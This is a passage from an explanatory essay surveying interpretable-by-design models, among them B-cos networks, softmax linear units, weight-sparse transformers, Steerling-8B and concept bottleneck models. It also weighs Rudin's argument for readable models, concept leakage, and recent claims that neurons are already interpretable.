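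Each neuron is still a linear step, but its weights depend on the input. For (4, 3), they are 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0), and 0.8 × 4 gives the output of 3.2. Multiplying the weights of all the layers gives a single matrix for the whole network:

f(**x**) = W(**x**)**x**

Convolutional B-cos networks have no bias terms (constants that an ordinary network adds in each layer), so the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the class score.

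The loss of accuracy varies with the architecture. According to *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), a B-cos ResNet-50 scored 75.9 percent on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. The loss was 5.0 points for one ConvNext network and 10.3 for the smallest vision transformer, but only 0.1 for a large transformer with a few convolutional layers at the start. B-cos networks have no bias terms, and for most of the convolutional networks with standard training, the gap disappeared when the ordinary versions had none either, so removing those terms seems to account for much of the loss.

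To evaluate the maps, the researchers arranged nine images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right image. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2 percent, while Integrated Gradients scored 26.9 percent on the ordinary network. The test doesn't check whether a network relies on shortcuts. A network that recognized horses by a copyright tag could get a perfect score, because the tag is part of the horse image.

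The contributions also do not predict how the output changes when the image changes. In the example with the input (4, 3), the second number contributes nothing because its weight is zero. But changing that number to zero raises the output from 3.2 to 4, because the new input, (4, 0), is perfectly aligned with the weights. A developer who finds the metal letter in a B-cos map would still need to add and remove the letter to measure its effect. The map also would not show whether the letter's size or shape mattered.

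Developers don't have to train B-cos networks from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) converted pretrained networks, including CLIP, into B-cos networks. The converted classifiers were as interpretable as B-cos networks trained from scratch, were often more accurate, and needed much less training.

### Softmax linear units

Language models have a problem that pixel contributions do not address: many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In 2022, a team at the AI company Anthropic tried to discourage this by changing the activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used

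SoLU(**x**) = **x** · softmax(**x**)

where the multiplication is element by element. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that occupies one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

With this change alone, the models performed like ordinary models that were 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding layer normalization, a step that rescales the activations, made models of up to 50 billion parameters perform like ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger. Performance matters because companies that spend millions of dollars on training are unlikely to accept a weaker model. Elhage and colleagues point out that anyone could get a readable model by replacing a network with a linear regression, but it would perform very poorly.

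To test readability, team members looked at the text that most activated a neuron, without knowing which kind of model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They succeeded for about 60 percent of neurons in the new models and 35 percent in the ordinary ones. At the largest model size, the rates were closer, at 42 and 33 percent, possibly because larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognize.

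The layer normalization added as a repair may also have undone part of the benefit. It enlarges activations that are small overall, so it can restore the spread-out features that the new function had suppressed. Some features may have become harder to find while others became easier. The team later lost confidence in its measure, because a neuron can have a clear meaning when strongly active but respond to unrelated things when weakly active.

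### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the model's connections instead of changing its activation function. After each training step, the OpenAI team set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

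The models learned to write Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average activation. At equal performance on ordinary code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed those components.

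The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the second signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. If the list has 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly write one.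 The researchers found that the model did have this previously unknown weakness, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than a sensible-looking diagram. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

The researchers spent about a day analyzing each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple, and they only partly understood the third. Compute is a bigger obstacle than analysis time. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most advanced models. The researchers had not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and translating between their activations. In early tests, changing the quotation mark signal in the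 sparse model also changed the dense model's output as expected.

A model can have a small circuit for a chosen task without being readable as a whole. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights are readable, without choosing tasks in advance. They set a weight to zero, found the places in the text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75 percent of the lost performance and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply recovered at most 25 percent.

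Short descriptions reliably held up on new text for 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the rate was 9.6 percent for the sparse model and 1.5 percent for the dense one. These results confirm that sparsity helps, but about 85 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from OpenAI's model had no short description that reliably held up.

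### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A concept bottleneck is harder to build into a language model, because no fixed list of concepts covers everything a text may need. In 2024, Ismail and colleagues addressed this problem in generative models by adding an unlabeled channel next to the named concepts. Guide Labs uses the same idea in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

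The model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and works on a block of them at a time. An ordinary transformer produces an activation **h** for each token. Before the final layer turns **h** into scores for possible words, a concept module splits it into three parts:

**h** = **k** + **u** + **ε**

Here **k** is a weighted sum of the directions for about 33,000 named concepts, **u** is the same for about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered in training, and **ε** is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so the score for a word *y* splits in the same way:

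ℓ_y = **k**ᵀ**w**_y + **u**ᵀ**w**_y + **ε**ᵀ**w**_y

where **w**_y holds the final layer's weights for that word. Suppose the score for "valve" is 6, of which 3.6 comes from the concept "cardiology", 0.5 from "plumbing", 1.4 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Switching off "cardiology" would lower the score to 2.4. A user can steer the model this way without retraining it.

Madsen and colleagues call this decomposition exact. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes how the model subtracts the concepts from the activation to get the remainder, then adds them back. The parts would therefore add up perfectly even if the concepts were random, so exactness matters less than how much of the score passes through named concepts and whether their names are accurate.

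Training addresses both. An automatic system labeled more than a trillion tokens of text, marking which concepts occur in each chunk, and the model learns to predict these labels. Training also switches off the remainder at random so that the model cannot depend on it too heavily. It also discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), over 84 percent of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. This figure combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the output a user could explain with the 33,000 names.

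A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that rewarding a model for matching concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The design partly addresses this objection because the named concepts enter the word scores directly, so changing the concepts changes the scores. But a concept's name could still be misleading. The concept module also makes up only 4 percent of the model's parameters, and the transformer that decides which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the entire model is understandable.

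Steerling-8B can also show which parts of the prompt mattered, by replacing each token with the "hidden" marker and measuring how the output changes. The model saw these markers throughout training, so it is used to such input, whereas deleting words from an ordinary model's prompt might produce input unlike its training data. A third function finds similar training texts. The February release described these as the data that "drove the output", but the later technical report describes them only as similar, which is all the method measures.

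The table shows results from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary with the same title as the technical report. Compute is relative to Steerling-8B, and the averages cover seven benchmarks. The last column leaves out the mathematics test GSM8K.

| Model | Compute | Average | GSM8K | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
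| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the other models on average, which is roughly right. It also says the model outperforms those with comparable compute. This is true for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored 10 points higher. The lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, and Steerling-8B had extra training on mathematics and code.

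These models differ in too many ways to show how much the concept module alone worsens performance. To measure that, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of compute. The module raised the loss by a small amount that did not grow with scale, and the company's measures of interpretability improved. If this is right, it is the most important result of the project, because an increase in loss that grew with scale would rule the design out for large models. But Guide Labs sells this approach and produced all the figures for Steerling-8B itself, and no outside group appears to have checked them. It has released the model's weights, so others could test the concepts, though repeating the scaling experiments would take far more compute.

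### Comparing the designs

| Design | What is readable | What stays opaque | Largest scale shown | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | The effect of every input | Little, if the inputs are few and meaningful | Tables of measurements | Misses interactions |
| Concept bottleneck model | How concepts determine the answer | How the network scores the concepts | Image classifiers | Little accuracy, but needs concept labels |
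| Prototype network | Which training images count, and how much | Why two regions match | Image classifiers | Ignores evidence that matches no prototype |
| B-cos network | Each pixel's contribution to the score | Which property of the pixels matters | ImageNet classifiers and CLIP | From none to 10.3 points on ImageNet |
| Softmax linear units | More single neurons, when strongly active | Features spread over many neurons | 50 billion parameters | Almost none |
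| Weight-sparse transformer | Whole circuits for simple tasks | Complex behavior and most single weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Steerling-8B | Each named concept's contribution to a word's score | The transformer that activates the concepts | 8 billion parameters | Small, fixed rise in loss (company's figure) |

Only the softmax linear units and the weight-sparse transformers came from findings about the insides of trained models. Researchers had found neurons with several unrelated meanings, explained them by superposition, and changed the design to prevent it. The finding concerned neural networks in general, and the aim from the start was to make them easier to study. Nobody explained a fault in a particular model and then retrained that model to fix it.

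The other designs came from a demand for transparency. Statisticians used additive models long before anyone looked inside deep networks, and concept bottlenecks and prototypes express a model's answers in terms people already use. B-cos networks and Steerling-8B are mixed cases. Their developers were responding to evidence that explanations of ordinary models are often unreadable or unfaithful, but that evidence concerned the explanation methods, not a fault the methods had found in a model. Julius Adebayo, who led the experiments in which explanations failed to reveal unknown cues, co-wrote the Steerling-8B report.

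Developers therefore have to decide separately to make a model readable, usually at the start of a project, because the feedback loop does not do this by itself. They then have to collect concept labels, accept lower accuracy or use more compute.

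## Which explanations a readable model still needs

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for building readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. It has three premises:

- A post-hoc explanation cannot be fully faithful to the model it describes.
- For a given task, many models are almost equally accurate, so a readable one often exists among them.
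- Where a wrong decision can do serious harm, developers should use the readable one.

The case for readable models is strong for tabular data, such as medical or criminal records. It is weaker for images and text, where the models that people call readable still have parts that need explaining.

### Whether an explanation must be wrong

An explanation that matched everything a model computes would be a copy of the model, and the developer could use it instead of the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and Rudin concludes that nobody can then trust the explanation or the model.

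An explanation can match a model's answers in every case and still be wrong about how the model reaches them. Suppose a model flags everyone with two or more past crimes, and a dataset contains four people with 0, 1, 2 and 3 past crimes. The first two belong to group A and the last two to group B. The rule "flag everyone in group B" reproduces all four answers, although the model never uses the group. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this kind of mistake with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the program's scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so including race could have improved the linear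 model's fit even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

This is a good argument against treating a simple model as a replacement for a complex one. It matters less for the feedback loop, where a developer needs one true statement about a cue. "This classifier detects horses by the copyright tag" leaves out most of what the classifier computes, but it is true, as Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed by erasing and pasting the tag. The same kind of test would show that the rule about group B is false, because changing a person's group would not change the model's answer.

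### Whether an accurate readable model exists

A limited dataset rarely singles out one best model. In Teso and Kersting's images of colored pixels, two rules each gave the right label every time. Statisticians call the models with close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

The evidence for tables is good. Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. A shorter form is also less likely to contain errors. If a clerk mistypes 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2 percent of forms with two entries.

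Interpreting a model can also make the next one more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results let the team correct errors in the data and abandon false assumptions about how the records were produced, which improved performance far more than changing the algorithm. The most accurate models they found were simple and used a few meaningful inputs.

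These examples come from Rudin's own field, and she makes the claim most firmly for data whose columns already mean something to people. She also extends it to image recognition, where she says developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) is more cautious and says that readable designs sometimes lower accuracy. It adds that any analysis of a model that fits the problem badly is suspect, so a developer who gives up too much accuracy may end up with a model that is easy to read but shows the wrong relationships.

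For images, the second premise holds only for a weaker kind of readability. Some B-cos networks are almost as accurate as ordinary ones, but their maps show only which pixels contributed, not what about those pixels mattered. For language, nobody has shown that a fully readable model can match the strongest opaque ones. Weight-sparse transformers need far more compute than ordinary models of the same ability, and most of Steerling-8B is an ordinary transformer. Even if a readable model exists, the Rashomon argument doesn't help a developer find it.

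Equal accuracy also doesn't mean equal robustness. The rule "predict a horse if the image has a copyright tag" is readable and would do well on many test images, even though it ignores the horse itself. Its advantage over an opaque model with the same fault is that a developer can see the problem without running any tests.

### Leakage in concept scores

Concept bottleneck models are designed to represent images as scores for named concepts, similar to the meaningful columns in a table. People can read the step from concept scores to answer, but there may be leakage, meaning that the scores carry information about the answer that the concept names do not describe.

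Suppose a pneumonia model has a single concept, fluid around the lung. Two X-rays show no fluid, but one comes from a hospital with many pneumonia patients and shows the metal letter that hospital uses to mark its X-rays. The network gives the X-ray with the letter a fluid score *c* of 0.3 and the other 0.1. The final step computes z = 40(*c* − 0.2) and turns it into a probability.

| Patient | Fluid visible? | Fluid score | Probability of pneumonia | Probability after setting the score to 0 |
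|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, many-case hospital | No | 0.3 | 98% | 0.03% |
| Healthy, few-case hospital | No | 0.1 | 2% | 0.03% |

Both scores are below 0.5, so the model has classified the concept correctly in both X-rays. A radiologist would read "no fluid" twice and not know why the answers differ. If the radiologist then corrects both scores to exactly 0, the true value, the model now misses the sick patient, because the correction erased the information about the hospital.

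Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the final step would remove the difference. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) calls unrounded scores soft labels and rounded ones hard labels, and attributes leakage to the soft labels. It also notes that researchers first demonstrated leakage in models whose two stages are trained together, and later in models whose second stage is trained separately on the finished concept scores. Training the stages one after the other therefore does not prevent leakage.

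*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), by Mahinpei and colleagues, measured how well each concept score predicted the other concepts. A score that carries only its own concept should predict the others no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. In every model, including those trained with the full list of concepts, the AUC was above 0.6 for all the other concepts. When the researchers left a concept out of the list, the remaining scores predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, so the network had passed the missing information through them. The 0.5 baseline assumes that the concepts are unrelated. In real X-rays, fluid and a clouded lung often occur together, so even a pure score for one would help predict the other.

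Adding an unlabeled score for the missing concept did not solve the problem. The score did not consistently come to represent that concept across repeated runs, and in some runs it could also carry information about the named concepts.

Margeloiu found a different fault in concept bottleneck models by applying post-hoc attribution methods to them. The parts of the input that these methods highlighted for each concept did not correspond to anything meaningful, so a score for "wing color" may not depend on the wing. Adebayo and colleagues showed that attribution maps can themselves be misleading, so this result is a reason to doubt the concepts but not proof that they are wrong. Editing the wing and measuring the change in the score would be a stronger test.

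Hard labels are the simplest of several remedies researchers have since tried, but they discard uncertainty that can be useful. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* gives a case where a model can recognize one class only by how uncertain the concept is. Uncertainty about whether a shadow is fluid could matter to a diagnosis in the same way, and a hard label would hide it.

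*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps the soft scores and adds a loss term that penalizes information in each score beyond its own concept. In the example, neither X-ray shows fluid, so this term would push the scores of 0.3 and 0.1 together. The paper reports that its models are more interpretable and that correcting their concepts has a sounder basis. Some researchers would rather not remove leakage altogether, and one 2026 paper is titled *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. When the list of concepts is incomplete, leaked information may be what keeps the model accurate. A developer would then have to choose between a less accurate model and one whose concept names don't fully explain its predictions.

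Removing leakage also does not remove shortcuts. If the metal letter predicts fluid in the training data, the network can use the letter to score fluid without any leakage, because the score still contains only an estimate of fluid.

### Prototypes that match for the wrong reason

Prototype networks have a similar weakness, because they can match image regions that don't look alike to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this with ProtoPNet, a well-known prototype network. They made its explanations misleading in two experiments, one using specially crafted noise and the other using JPEG compression artifacts.

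Compression, unlike crafted noise, is part of ordinary data collection and doesn't require anyone to want to fool the network. If one hospital compresses its X-rays and another does not, a region could match a prototype partly because both come from compressed images. The user would see two patches of lung side by side and assume that the network had compared the tissue. A developer could test for this by compressing the same X-ray to different degrees and checking whether the similarity scores change.

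### Whether people make better decisions with readable models

The premise about high stakes depends on what people do with a readable model. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes how Google replaced the official air quality index with a company's opaque model during the 2018 California wildfires. Rudin mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. She also points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. If they could read the model, they would see the omission and allow for it.

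These cases show the harm that opaque models can do, but not how often people would catch a readable model's mistakes. Suppose an opaque model makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 diagnoses and a readable model makes 500. The readable model is the better choice only if doctors catch at least 200 more of its mistakes than of the opaque model's, without overruling correct answers.

*HIVE* (2021) tested visual explanations from four methods with nearly 1,000 people. One method, GradCAM, makes attribution maps for ordinary networks. The other three are models meant to be readable: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image patches, ProtoPNet, and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Explanations made people trust even incorrect predictions, and the explanations for correct and incorrect predictions were too similar for people to tell which predictions were correct.

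The result for prototypes may be partly due to the questions *HIVE* asked. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people had to give detailed ratings of vague qualities, on which opinions vary widely. *HIVE* also sorted the prototypes by class and hid how strongly each one had matched, so participants did not see how the network had reached its answer. A fairer display might have helped them, though the 2023 paper accepts that some prototypes make no sense to people.

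In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people models that made the same predictions but used few or many inputs, and either showed or hid the calculation. People who saw a simple model's calculation were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who were shown a calculation were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

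This result is the most troubling for Rudin's third premise because it concerns simple numerical models, where her case is otherwise strongest. Readable models could still be useful, though. The participants were judging individual predictions, whereas the grid engineers in New York had time to study a model and correct its data. Developers are more like the engineers, so readability may help them more than it helps the people who use the finished model.

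### What remains to be explained

Readable designs leave up to three things unexplained. One is the encoder, the network that turns pixels or words into concepts, though the concepts make its faults easier to locate. The earlier pneumonia model had weights of 4 for a clouded lung and 1 for fluid. A developer could paste the metal letter into X-rays and record both concept scores. If the letter raised the clouded-lung score from 0.2 to 0.6 and left the fluid score unchanged, it would add 1.6 to the pneumonia score. The developer would still need this insertion test, but would know which concept to correct.

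A model may also pass information through a channel outside its named concepts. In Steerling-8B, this channel is explicit and consists of the discovered concepts and the remainder. In a concept bottleneck model, it can be unintended leakage. A developer can switch off an explicit channel, or round the concept scores, and measure how much accuracy falls. A large drop means the named concepts explain less of the model's performance than they appear to.

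Finally, a readable model doesn't explain why it learned the weights it has. The additive model in the previous section gave patients 2 points for coming from a particular hospital. Its graph shows the size of this effect but not its cause, which could be sicker patients, a different way of recording diagnoses, or an error in the data. Similarly, Rudin's three rules predict arrests, so they depend partly on whom the police arrest, but reading the rules does not show how much. To find out, a developer has to examine the data, or change it and retrain.

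An additive model with a few meaningful inputs has only this last gap, since it has no encoder or hidden channel. This is another reason readable models work best on tabular data.

### Designing models so that explanations can be tested

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), by Madsen and colleagues, argues that neither side's approach in this debate has been fruitful, because both rest on doubtful beliefs about faithfulness. One side believes that people can explain only models designed to be explained, and the other believes that this restriction is unnecessary and reduces performance too much. One alternative the paper considers is to keep a powerful model but design it so that its explanations can be tested.

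For text, the natural way to test an explanation is to hide a word it ranks as important and see whether the answer changes. In an ordinary model, though, the gap itself can disturb the answer. If hiding the top-ranked word lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.5, but hiding a random word lowers it to 0.55, the test gives little evidence that the top-ranked word mattered. If the model had seen text with random gaps throughout training, hiding a random word might lower the probability only to 0.88, and the drop to 0.5 would then be good evidence. Steerling-8B already allows this kind of test.

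This position partly answers Rudin's first premise. The explanations would still be incomplete, but a user could measure how often they were wrong. It also takes less work than making the whole computation readable. Hiding words shows which ones mattered but not how the model used them, so a developer who needed to know how would still have to examine the model's internals. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* itself warns that researchers on both sides took faithfulness for granted and could easily do so again with the new designs.

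### The claim that ordinary networks are already readable

If ordinary networks were readable, developers would not need special designs. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata of Goodfire argues that they largely are. He had helped establish the opposite view. He and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an early image network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons led many researchers to accept the superposition hypothesis, which also motivated softmax linear units.

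Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which both cat faces and car fronts have. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to the face of a dobermann. Cammarata attributes most other mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

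He blames the original confusion on weak tools and faults in the architecture that made the last layers of InceptionV1 learn badly. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. He found broadly readable networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for more general concepts, such as all cars, whereas superposition would have predicted more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. If others can reproduce this, it would be an example of changes meant to improve learning also making a model more readable.

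There is less evidence for the claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, counted separately) have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He says the numbers depend on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the *Titanic* and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines.

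Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not comparable with the later 90 percent. Hindustan Times reports a more comparable result, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project. Because the model is the same, the whole increase must come from better tools and a different standard, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues had found a single rule for 35 percent of ordinary neurons, using another standard again.

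A loose standard is dangerous because people can find a common theme in almost any list. The newsletter Hyperdimensional, which is sympathetic to the essay, gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests that all of them were made in Italy. The label fits, but it is only a guess until it correctly predicts how the neuron responds to new examples. If the label is right, the neuron should respond to Italian coffee machines and ignore German sports cars.

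In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) test descriptions in a similar way. They check whether a description predicts when a neuron is active and whether it can be used to write new inputs that activate the neuron. They also compare neurons with random directions. They conclude that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions fit them. Cammarata co-wrote the paper and the other authors also work at Goodfire, so it is not an independent check.

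*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship program at Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This supports the claim that single neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed, though a neuron could still do different jobs at different times. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of them related to the fact.

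A list of labeled neurons therefore does not yet explain an answer. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, worries that nobody could guarantee a complete picture, because neurons that look harmless might do something harmful in combination. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he also finds Cammarata's definition of a single meaning too loose and does not think the essay changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's inner workings, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

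Even the modest version of the claim would be useful for the feedback loop. Everyone who examines a model finds the same neurons, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained on it can learn different features. A developer who found a neuron for the metal letter could be sure that it was part of the network and not a product of the tool. They would still have to switch it off to see whether the diagnosis changed.
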